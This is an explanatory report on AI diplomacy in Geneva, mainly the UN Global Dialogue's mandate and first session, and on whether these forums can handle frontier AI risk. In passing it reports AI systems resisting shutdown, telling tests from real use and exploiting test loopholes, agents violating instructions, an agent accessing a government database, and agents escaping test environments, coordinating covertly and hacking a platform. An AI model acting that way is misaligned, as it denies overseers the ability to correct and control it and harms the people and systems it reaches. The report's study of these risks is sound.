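# Intergovernmental AI dialogues in Geneva and whether they can address frontier capability and safety risks

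## What the Geneva talks are and what is meant by frontier risk

Governments meet in Geneva to discuss artificial intelligence (AI) in several different settings. Diplomats, researchers and campaigners disagree about whether any of these meetings can deal with the dangers of the most capable AI systems, and the answer depends partly on the meeting. In May 2024 American and Chinese officials held their first official talks on AI in the city. In July 2026 the United Nations (UN) opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance there, in which all 193 member states may take part. A much older set of talks concerns weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Switzerland will also host an international summit on AI in June 2027.

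Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation, told the interviewer Mark Leon Goldberg that the UN's work on AI began in 2013, when a report to the Human Rights Council raised the problem of autonomous weapons. The Geneva weapons talks followed in 2014. The oldest of these forums therefore predates modern chatbots by years and was set up to deal with a different kind of machine from the ones that now cause most alarm.

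### Frontier AI, capability and risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of task, such as writing, programming or planning research, whereas a narrow system does only one, such as playing chess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition. The report reviews the scientific evidence on AI risks to inform governments, and its advisory panel has members from more than 30 countries and international organisations.

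The frontier includes systems that a developer has built but not released. This matters more than it used to. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk limits, so a government that looks only at products on sale will miss part of the frontier. (The panel is a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed to report evidence to the Global Dialogue. It makes no policy recommendations.)

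Frontier capabilities are also advancing quickly. According to one study cited by the United Nations panel, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. If that pace holds, the length will grow roughly three- to sevenfold between the Global Dialogue's first session in July 2026 and the Swiss summit in June 2027. At the weapons talks, Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer complained that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

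Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models. The United Nations panel found that most other countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess these models. Most governments at the Geneva talks would therefore be discussing systems that they did not build and cannot examine themselves.

A capability is what a system can do, and how well, under particular conditions. A risk is a harm that may follow, and its size depends on how likely and how severe the harm is. Bengio and colleagues describe a competition in which an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, which is a measure of capability. Companies can use the same skill to fix their software, and criminals can use it to break in. Whether attackers or defenders will gain more remains uncertain.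 The risk depends on who has the system, what safeguards the developer has added and how well the likely targets defend themselves.

Two governments can therefore accept the same test result and still disagree about the danger. A capability threshold is an agreed level of ability at which developers must test, report or restrict a system. Such thresholds are attractive because testers can at least measure a capability before anyone comes to harm. But Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected.

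The same report sorts frontier risks into misuse, malfunctions and harm to whole systems.

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The amount of practical help a novice would get is hard to judge, since making a weapon takes materials as well as instructions. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. This complicates diplomacy because a government in the talks may itself be one of the users that an agreement would have to restrain.

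A malfunction occurs when a system fails to work as its developer or user intended. Many are mundane, such as an invented fact or faulty code. The extreme case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The United Nations panel cites laboratory cases in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These cases fall well short of loss of control outside the laboratory, but avoiding shutdown is one of the behaviors that would make such a loss hard to reverse.

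Assessments of how close AI systems are to an actual loss of control differ by source and date. In February 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. They defined loss of control strictly, as a situation in which nobody has a clear path to regaining control. Their evidence stops in December 2025, so their judgement is best read as a description of that year. By July the United Nations panel was warning that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems do not exist, and that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating. The two reports are not fully independent, since Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the panel behind the second.

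Harm to whole systems comes from the spread of AI through an economy or a society, and it can happen without any single AI system failing dramatically. If most banks relied on the same two or three models to judge their investments, for example, an error common to those models could lead all the banks to sell at once, and markets would fall even though each bank had acted sensibly given the information it had. The evidence so far concerns jobs, where Bengio and colleagues found signs of falling demand for early-career workers in some occupations, such as writing, but no effect yet on overall employment.

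Many people call this last kind of harm "systemic risk", but the European Union's AI Act uses the phrase to mean the risk of large-scale harm from the most powerful models. That definition would include much of what this report counts as misuse or malfunction, so two delegations could agree to work on systemic risk and have different dangers in mind.

### Dialogue, negotiation and treaty

A dialogue is a meeting at which governments exchange views and information without taking on new obligations. The Global Dialogue was designed as one. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually called resolution 79/325, created it as a platform "to discuss international cooperation" and to share good practice. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the event states that the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum".

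In a negotiation, governments bargain over the wording of a text they mean to adopt. The text may be a political declaration, which has moral weight but no legal force, or a treaty, which binds the states that join it under international law. A treaty does not bind states that stay out, which is a serious limit when only a few states have frontier developers within their borders. To get from a dialogue to a treaty, states must agree to negotiate, accept a text, and then ratify it at home. They may not get past the first step. At the weapons talks in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead, as Løvold (2026) recounts in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Løvold favours a treaty and regards this as a defeat. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, took a milder view, saying in Anews'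 *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) that the path to a binding agreement was still open.

The weapons talks also run on the consensus rule, under which states adopt a text only if no participating state objects. This is a little weaker than unanimity, since a state that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons fairly soon, but opposition from a few military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented this.

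A ban on a technology does little if the states that own the technology never accepted the ban. The rule gives those states a reason to stay in the talks, though campaigners understandably dislike it. A vote cannot make objecting states negotiate, even when the majority is large. In October 2026, by the count of the International Committee of the Red Cross in Anews, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on autonomous weapons, but they could not bring the objectors into negotiations.

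Each session of the Global Dialogue ends with a co-chairs' summary rather than a text that states must agree on. The summary is an account of the meeting by its two chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, and it binds no government. The United Nations presents this as a deliberate choice that lets every country take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal negotiation. That claim has some merit, since no state can veto a summary it does not have to approve. For the same reason, no state has promised to do anything the summary contains.

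All of these talks are official, so delegates speak for their governments and can commit or embarrass them by what they say. Unofficial talks, often called track 2, bring together experts or former officials who do not speak for their governments. These participants can try out an idea that no serving diplomat would risk proposing, and drop it without anyone losing face. They cannot commit a state to anything, so whatever they work out still has to reach officials who can.

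The Global Dialogue is an official meeting, but companies, universities and campaign groups attend as well as governments. Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* notes that nobody may attend solely in a personal capacity. Members of the Scientific Panel, by contrast, serve in a personal capacity, so a Chinese and an American member can sign the same assessment of loss of control, as they did in July 2026, while their governments remain free to disregard it.

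### The four Geneva formats

| Format | Who takes part | Subject | What the meeting can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue (first session 6–7 July 2026) | All 193 UN member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | AI governance outside the military domain | A co-chairs' summary, which binds no government |
| 2024 Geneva talks (14 May 2024) | Officials of the United States and China | The risks of advanced AI and each side's approach to them | An exchange of views, and any understanding that the two governments choose to reach |
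| Weapons talks (since 2014) | The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Lethal autonomous weapons | A text that states adopt by consensus, possibly a binding protocol |
| Geneva AI Summit (21–22 June 2027) | Governments, international organisations, companies, researchers and civil society | AI as a source of prosperity, and its trustworthy and safe use | Partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches |

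The entries for the summit come from Swiss plans published in August 2026. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) states that the summit aims for partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from the federal communications office (BAKOM), adds that the agenda will stay flexible enough to reflect new developments. Neither announcement mentions a binding text.

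These formats only partly cover frontier AI. The UN General Assembly listed seven areas for the Global Dialogue, including closing gaps in skills and computing power, human rights, and open-source software. The list does not name frontier systems, and the closest area is "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The same resolution excludes AI for military purposes. The weapons talks deal only with lethal autonomous weapons, so a frontier model that an army uses to plan cyberattacks falls outside both forums. The United States and China could discuss such a case directly, and in September 2026 they agreed on a new AI dialogue of their own.

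Much of this happens in Geneva because the institutions were already there. The General Assembly scheduled the first Global Dialogue alongside the annual AI summit of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and the weapons convention holds its conferences in the city. Switzerland also wants to host such events. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that Swiss President Guy Parmelin called Geneva "the epicentre of multilateralism" when announcing the 2027 event.

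People who want governments to act on frontier risk disagree about where they should do so, and some doubt that it should come first. Supporters of open forums argue, as the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page does, that no country can address AI's risks alone and that every country should take part. Others would leave the matter to the United States and China because their companies build nearly all frontier systems. Many developing countries and human rights groups would put development and rights first, and worry more about who gets access to AI and whom it already harms than about its most extreme dangers. Campaigners for binding limits have lost patience with discussion and want treaty negotiations with a deadline, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) shows.

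## The UN Global Dialogue: its mandate, its rules and its first session

The Global Dialogue began as a commitment in the Global Digital Compact, a set of promises on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted on 22 September 2024. They agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and start a dialogue on governing it, but put off deciding how either would work. Eleven months later, on 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly settled those details by adopting resolution 79/325 without a vote. A month after that, its president chaired a meeting in New York to launch the Dialogue, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched*.

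The resolution was adopted without a vote, which means no government disliked the text enough to force one. This gives the Dialogue considerable legitimacy. It probably also explains the modest mandate, since any provision that a major power strongly opposed would have made the resolution harder to pass.

Late in the talks, negotiators restricted the Scientific Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, a change that matters for frontier AI. In a June 2025 draft for the UN General Assembly, they had written only that the resolution "focuses on" AI in the non-military domain. A co-chair could have read that as a description of the document, which would have left later meetings free to go further. By 17 July, the next draft applied the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the final text kept that wording.

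### What the Dialogue may discuss and produce

In paragraph 4 of the resolution, the UN General Assembly gave the Dialogue two broad goals. It should help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and it should help close digital divides within and between countries. Seven topics follow:

- (a) safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
- (b) gaps in capacity, including developing countries' access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills
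- (c) the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- (d) the interoperability of governance approaches, meaning how well different countries' rules work together
- (e) human rights
- (f) transparency, accountability and human oversight, in line with international law
- (g) open-source software, open data and open AI models

A co-chair who wanted to discuss frontier AI could easily do so. The list of topics is introduced by "including", so it is not exhaustive, and loss of control would fit under (a) or (f). But safety is only one of the seven topics, and the two goals above the list are about development. Topic (g) can also conflict with topic (a), because a developer that withholds a dangerous model is not making it open.

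The Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, alongside another UN event. That is very little time. If each of the 163 national delegations that came to Geneva in 2026 had spoken for three minutes, their statements alone would have taken more than eight hours.

The president of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, and they identify its main topics and write the summary. These two ambassadors could therefore put capability thresholds at the top of the agenda, or leave them off it, without a vote.

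The co-chairs have no means of finding things out for themselves. The Assembly gave neither the Dialogue nor the Panel the power to question a developer or test a model. It told the UN secretariat to support both bodies from existing resources, and it invited voluntary donations. It also allowed no more than two Panel members of the same nationality, so Americans and Chinese can hold at most four of the 40 seats between them, despite their countries' lead in frontier AI.

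The resolution goes beyond discussion only in paragraph 8, where the Assembly asked the co-chairs of the second session, in 2027, to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings" about priority areas for AI governance. The Dialogue is not a negotiating forum, as the United Nations says, but governments that have to agree on a shared text will be doing something quite close to negotiating.

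### From the 2025 rehearsal to the opening in Geneva

Geneva had already hosted a similar meeting. On 10 July 2025, while diplomats in New York were still redrafting the resolution, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) held its own AI Governance Dialogue during its annual AI for Good summit. Officials from the United Arab Emirates and France chaired it. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reports more than 10,000 participants from around 170 countries and condenses the discussions into "Ten Pillars for AI Governance". ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) offers these pillars as a possible input to the UN's Dialogue.

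At the 2025 meeting, Brian Tse, head of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, opened one session with four frontier risks: misuse, accidents, loss of control and harm to society as a whole, according to Digital Watch's *From principles to practice* (2025). Its hosts billed the half-hour session as "AI governance speed dating", so there was too little time to explore the subject in depth. Still, the idea that AI might escape human control was not new to Geneva's AI diplomats in 2026.

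The Global Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026 at the Palexpo conference centre in Geneva. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. More than 1,000 organisations outside government also took part.

The co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, opened the meeting. Tammsaar said the aim was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them", and to find areas where governments agree, according to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the opening. He also hoped for a "San Francisco moment" for AI, a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN. The comparison is awkward because that conference produced a treaty, which the Dialogue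 cannot do.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, came closer to addressing frontier risk. He asked for "common baselines for frontier systems", shared methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and a common resolve that systems with global reach must meet high standards. He did not say what the baselines would contain or who would hold developers to them.

Guterres was far more specific about children. He proposed that companies pledge not to release any AI system accessible to children without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. Companies would also have to stop their systems from generating sexual images of children and ensure that the systems connect a child in distress to human help. A government could write these rules into law fairly quickly, but it would have to work out what a baseline for frontier systems means before legislating one.

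Guterres also told delegates that the Dialogue was about civilian AI, but that "AI does not respect that line". He then called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and nobody stopped him. In practice, the exclusion of military AI restricts what the Panel may study and what the Dialogue may take up as its own business, but speakers can still raise any subject.

The Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its preliminary report that morning. The Panel's members had written it in about three months. Tammsaar later said their central message was that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to verify and govern them.

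### What ministers asked for

Ministers and other heads of delegation gave statements on the first day and the second afternoon. Several spoke about frontier AI, but they disagreed about what the problem was. Some treated it as something to test and contain. The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* records that Roberto Viola, speaking for the European Union, told the plenary that frontier AI was reaching capabilities unimaginable even a few weeks before. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, announced plans for a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems.

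Russia's deputy minister for digital development complained that model developers, cloud providers and chipmakers restrict access to frontier technology. Indonesia's minister summed up her country's position as "capacity before compliance". The Maldives' minister argued that AI governance should be judged by whether a government on a small, distant island can use these tools safely for its people. A country in that position has little reason to use its three minutes of speaking time on capability thresholds for models it cannot afford to run.

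Romania's delegate welcomed the bilateral dialogue then under way between the leading AI powers and hoped it would deepen. The remark is slight evidence that at least one government expected some of the most serious questions to be settled outside the UN Dialogue.

Four thematic discussions ran alongside the plenaries. The United Nations had grouped the seven topics of paragraph 4 into four clusters: AI's opportunities and implications, AI divides, safety, and human rights. The safety cluster merged topics (a) and (d) under the title "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: interoperability and compatibility of approaches". Much of the time set aside for safety therefore went to how national rules fit together.

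Some issues relevant to frontier risk came up outside the safety cluster. ITU reports, under the heading of AI divides, that developing countries need help evaluating AI systems and reporting incidents. A right to see a model's test results is of little use to a country without people who can evaluate the model. Urvashi Aneja, who directs the Indian research studio Digital Futures Lab, called the lack of oversight capacity one of the least-discussed divides.

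### The discussion on safe, secure and trustworthy AI

The safety discussion took almost three hours on 7 July. The fullest record is the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript that gets many speakers' names wrong. Paula Bogantes Zamora, a minister from Costa Rica, led the session with Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with companies, researchers and campaign groups on responsible AI.

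"The world does not need more AI principles," Bogantes said. She argued that it lacked a common way to prove that anyone was following the existing ones. She proposed starting with "minimal viable interoperability", under which governments would agree before the 2027 session on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, incident reports that different authorities can read, and methods for evaluating AI in many languages. Later they would work towards recognising each other's tests, audits and certificates.

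If a British institute tested a new model's ability to help with cyberattacks, Costa Rica's plan could eventually allow a regulator in San José to rely on the result without repeating the test, which the regulator probably could not do itself. By Bogantes's figures, the United States and China produced 94 of the world's 107 notable AI models in 2025, so nearly every government would be relying on evidence produced by others. Each government would still decide for itself how much danger to accept.

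Even the minimal version may be hard to build. Syed Ahmed of Infosys, an Indian technology company, described an attempt to use AI to match up different rulebooks. He said that "transparency" in a standard from the International Organization for Standardization means that a model's workings can be explained, while under the EU's AI Act it means keeping logs and other evidence. A company that matches the rules by this word therefore learns almost nothing about what it has to do. The United Arab Emirates' science adviser similarly complained that no two regulators define "high-risk AI" alike.

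Japan's experience was more encouraging. Its officials had been comparing the Hiroshima Process, a code for developers of advanced AI that grew out of the G7 group of rich democracies, with the Southeast Asian countries' framework. Yoichi Iida, a Japanese government adviser, reported many more similarities than gaps. Both are voluntary, though, and governments can overlook differences in guidance more easily than differences in law.

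Independent testing had the broadest support. France's delegate said developers had begun to withdraw models they judged too dangerous for anyone to use, and asked governments to cooperate on independent evaluation before release. Latvia wanted independent tests of high-risk applications for as long as they are in use, with open benchmarks that cover smaller languages. Seema Malhotra, a British minister, described the work of the UK's AI Security Institute and an international network on AI measurement and evaluation that the UK chairs.

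Pakistan's delegate accepted the need for tests but objected to who designs them. He argued that a handful of states and companies set the standards and then ask everyone else to accept assurances they cannot check. "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess," he said. He wanted the UN to develop safety norms and developing countries to get the tools and expertise to run evaluations themselves. His objection also matters for catastrophic risk, because if most governments distrust the tests, they have little reason to act on a bad result.

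Incident reporting also drew wide support. The Emirati adviser pointed out that no shared system exists and nobody has a legal duty to report, so regulators in one country may never learn of a failure in another until it happens to them. Latvia asked for reports to cover corrupted training data as well. While gathering text for a multilingual model, it had found millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network and had no channel for warning others. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that G7 leaders had discussed sharing information about incidents a few weeks earlier at Evian, so the idea could also move forward in a smaller forum.

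An Indian research centre made incident reporting its main request. Its specialist, Geetha Raju, could not get a visa in time, so a colleague read out her contribution. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, added that incident reports should record who suffered the harm as well as which model caused it.

Only one speaker, Qinghua Lu, proposed that governments set a risk limit and bar anyone from deploying a system that exceeds it. Lu works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and sits on the Scientific Panel. She wanted evaluation to begin during training, continue after release and involve independent third parties. Each country would set its own limit, so a developer might be able to release a model in one country after another had blocked it. No government in the discussion took up the idea or suggested a threshold that several countries could share.

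The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report gave the clearest warning about loss of control, calling the task of keeping more powerful agents under human control "an urgent and persistent problem". The Universal Postal Union came nearest to making the same point. Its representative recalled the Panel's warning about agents that depart from their instructions, and said that in the postal system, one operator's automated decision to flag a parcel immediately affects everyone further along the route.

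Several governments spoke about human control, but they mostly meant having people review individual decisions. Brazil's delegate, Eugênio Garcia, insisted that people must have the final say over decisions that AI supports, such as those about credit, jobs or public services. Lithuania defended keeping a "human in the loop" at critical points. A law can require a bank to have an employee review each loan refusal, but it is much less useful against a system that has learned to evade review, which is the case raised in the safety report. Diplomats who report "broad support for human oversight" could be describing governments that agreed on reviewing decisions but did not discuss systems that evade review.

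Not everyone thought catastrophic risk deserved more time. Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, argued that the most widespread harm was already coming from faked images, cloned voices and general doubt about what is real. His point also has some bearing on frontier risk, because governments that cannot agree on what happened will struggle to respond to a serious AI incident.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government spoke in the safety discussion, and neither did any company that builds frontier models. Without them, it is hard to call the discussion a serious exchange on frontier safety, whatever they did in other parts of the programme. The businesses that spoke mostly buy, adapt or audit AI. Concordia AI, an organisation based in Beijing, offered a Chinese perspective but could not speak for the Chinese government.

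The format would have limited an exchange in any case. Panellists had three minutes each, and the moderator cut off Bilge Demirköz, a member of the Scientific Panel, before she finished presenting its findings. Speakers from the floor read prepared statements until the microphones switched off. Midway through, the organisers asked everyone in the room to find a stranger, agree on a single priority in four minutes, and hand it in at the door on a Post-it note. The exercise was a friendly way to collect opinions from a large crowd, but it did not require anyone to defend or change a position.

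In their closing remarks, Finlay and Bogantes included independent testing, incident reporting and a shared minimum baseline, but did not mention Lu's threshold or the risk of losing control of an AI system.

### What reached the co-chairs' summary

Tammsaar closed the Dialogue by telling delegates that the world had enough principles and ambition but lacked practical mechanisms. He passed on a challenge from one of the discussions to come to the 2027 session with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments".

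The co-chairs published their summary in September 2026. They observed four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. (ODET is the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies.)

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
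- Divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, must count throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place for the cooperation this requires.

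None of the four mentions frontier systems, thresholds, loss of control, independent testing or incident reporting, although the last two had plenty of support in the safety discussion. The phrase "inclusive and interoperable approaches" faintly reflects Costa Rica's proposal. The only specific safety concern among the four is the protection of children, on which Guterres had offered concrete rules.

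The co-chairs could reasonably have listed testing and incident reporting, which had support from countries as different as France, Latvia and the United Arab Emirates. Their caution is understandable, because they were reporting where governments seemed to agree, and there was little agreement on frontier risk. They also had to describe the views of 163 delegations without a vote to guide them, which encourages uncontroversial statements.

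In CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*, campaigners urged the co-chairs to include "red lines" in the summary, such as prohibitions on social scoring, biometric mass surveillance and AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The last of these is a frontier risk, but the four areas include no prohibitions on it or anything else.

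The Global Network Initiative, which works on human rights in the technology industry, criticised the meeting along similar lines. Its paper *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* contends that participants seldom examined the role of frontier companies in a way that made clear who was responsible, and that warfare and domestic surveillance were largely missing from the discussion. The complaint about warfare is really about the mandate, which covers only civilian uses of AI. But police use of AI is civilian and raises obvious human rights questions, so governments could have discussed domestic surveillance and mostly did not.

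### New York in May 2027

The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the president of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea, according to the United Nations. The meeting will draw on the Scientific Panel's next annual report.

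Williams and Cha have a harder job than their predecessors because paragraph 8 requires them to seek those common understandings among governments. They must take the earlier summaries into account. Because the four areas do not mention frontier AI, a government that wants frontier testing among the UN's priorities will find little support in the Geneva summary. It can still cite the Panel's evidence and what delegates said in the safety discussion, and the co-chairs may draw on contributions from outside government.

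The resolution does not specify how governments should reach agreement or what happens if they fail, and nothing in it would make the result binding. The common understandings would go to a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact during the General Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether to continue the mandates of the Dialogue and the Panel.

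The Assembly has not chosen a location for a third session. If it renews the Dialogue and keeps alternating between the two cities, delegates would return to Geneva in 2028.

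## The case for dealing with frontier risk in forums open to every country

People who want the UN to take up frontier risk generally concede that the Global Dialogue cannot bind anyone. Their case starts from the fact that frontier AI can harm a country that builds none. On 23 September 2026, for example, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Joris de Mooij recounts the incident in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University. Australia can pass laws about such agents, but OpenAI is in California.

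*We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Paula Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay, 2026) cites a warning to G20 finance ministers from Andrew Bailey, chair of the international Financial Stability Board, that AI threatens an already shaky financial system. It adds that many institutions now depend on the same few models and cloud providers, so one exploited weakness can spread rapidly. A crisis that began abroad could therefore reach a country whose own banks were careful.

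Every country therefore has a stake in frontier safety, but that does not mean every country has to take part in the talks. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear arsenals through agreements with each other, which made people in other countries safer too. The case for an open forum depends on its providing something that a small one cannot.

Camelli and de Mooij argue in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) that open forums offer legitimacy. They accept that bodies such as the G7 can move faster on technical standards, but argue that rules written by a small club will reflect the club's power. They cite figures showing that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, while over 150 countries have no such centre. In a July statement carried in IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and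 inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), the United Nations similarly complained that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in governing it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* finds the same reasoning in the UN's work on a tax convention, which many countries want because they consider the existing division of taxing rights unfair.

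Legitimacy also helps with enforcement, because a government is more likely to enforce a safety limit that it helped to set. If only a few countries enforce a limit, there are many places to evade it, since anyone can download an open-weight model and run it wherever there are enough chips. This is probably the best argument for a universal forum, and it gets stronger as dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models.

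Giving every government a seat may, however, push frontier risk down the agenda. Before the July session, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions on what the Dialogue should discuss. IT-Online reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The pressure to keep frontier risk on the agenda may therefore have to come from the companies, researchers and campaigners who also attend.

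The last argument for open forums is that most governments cannot investigate a frontier system themselves and need someone they trust to do it for them. In allAfrica's *Global Push for AI Governance Amid Warnings of 'Catastrophic Harm'*, Yoshua Bengio warned that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. A minister in a small country might dismiss this warning from an American company, or suspect a commercial motive, but would find it harder to dismiss from a panel that the minister's own government helped to appoint.

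The Scientific Panel can also work fairly quickly. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By September the Panel had published a brief on the incident, according to the Center on International Cooperation. But the Global Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027.

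### Proposals for the second session

Bogantes and Finlay want to close that gap. They led the safety discussion in Geneva, where their closing remarks left out capability thresholds. They went further in Fortune on 21 September 2026, days after several chief executives of leading AI companies had called for slower development. They proposed that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds, publish their safety protocols, and report incidents after release.

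The UN cannot order any of this, but it could take the proposed steps immediately. The first is a formal channel to carry the Panel's evidence into the Dialogue before May. The Panel must already present its findings at every session, but governments can easily ignore a presentation. De Mooij's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) suggests that the new co-chairs use the Panel's work to guide their consultations and structure the session. They would not need anyone's permission, so this is the easiest proposal to carry out. Someone would still have to turn the evidence into options for governments, because the Panel is not allowed to recommend policies.

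Their second proposal is for the UN to assemble a common reference baseline for safety from existing texts. They name the OECD's AI principles, the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the 2024 summit in Seoul, along with technical standards. The Seoul commitments matter most for frontier risk, since the companies that signed them promised to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. Using existing texts saves years of drafting, but China belongs to neither the OECD nor the G7, and its diplomats may ask why a UN baseline should begin with documents they did not help write.

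Third, Bogantes and Finlay want a trust fund, like the one that supports the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so that poorer governments, researchers and campaigners can take part. They also want a few countries to run cross-border regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under the supervision of several regulators at once. Financial regulators already do this through their own network. The method suits a loan-scoring tool better than a frontier model, because a model's ability to help people make weapons should be tested before any customer uses it.

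The two call their proposals "no regret" actions, meaning steps with no downside. That slightly overstates the case for the baseline, because if governments agreed on a weak one, a developer could cite the UN's text as proof of good conduct without changing its practices.

Camelli and de Mooij had set out a far more ambitious plan in January 2026. They want the Dialogue to produce a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single document with six annexes:

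- a framework for evaluating frontier models
- a declaration on AI and the integrity of information
- a framework for access to computing power, data and skills
- guidelines for governments' own use of AI
- a mechanism to help different countries' rules work together
- a paper on how the many existing institutions should fit together

The first annex deals most directly with frontier risk. Under it, the Panel and national regulators would develop a common way to test frontier models, with shared risk categories, minimum transparency requirements and thresholds beyond which developers would have to disclose certain information about a model. The annexes would begin as non-binding frameworks, and governments would negotiate the final text over 24 months before sending it to the General Assembly.

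Camelli and de Mooij's plan relies on the Panel to define evaluation protocols and recommend benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with the Panel's duty to stay out of policy. They also acknowledge that testers would need developers' cooperation, since only the developers have the necessary information about their models.

By the end of September, de Mooij saw more clearly why agreement would be difficult. He wrote in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) that the inclusiveness that gives the Dialogue its legitimacy also makes it harder for governments to agree on anything substantial. He thinks the work done between the two sessions will determine whether wide participation leads to common understanding. This seems right, since the session itself lasts two days.

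The European Union supports the Dialogue for somewhat different reasons. It already has binding rules for general-purpose models, so it does not need the UN to write them. Its statement in Geneva before the first session, *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, asked above all for the Dialogue to bring coherence to existing initiatives and avoid fragmenting AI governance further. The EU also wanted interactive sessions instead of the usual plenary speeches, and a mechanism to track whether governments carry out the principles they agree on. It listed safety among many possible topics, including multilingualism, gender equality and environmental impact, and made a separate, specific request on child safety. European diplomats would probably welcome a session on frontier testing, but they did not ask for one in this statement.

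Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026), who write on AI policy in Asia, call for similar arrangements in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration*: a short list of workstreams with named people in charge, a regular reporting cycle and a formal route for outside evidence. They treat training for regulators, judges and auditors as the foundation of the project. They also admit that Asian policymakers, busy keeping up with foreign technology, have barely begun to discuss catastrophic risk. An open forum could at least start that discussion in places where no national institute will.

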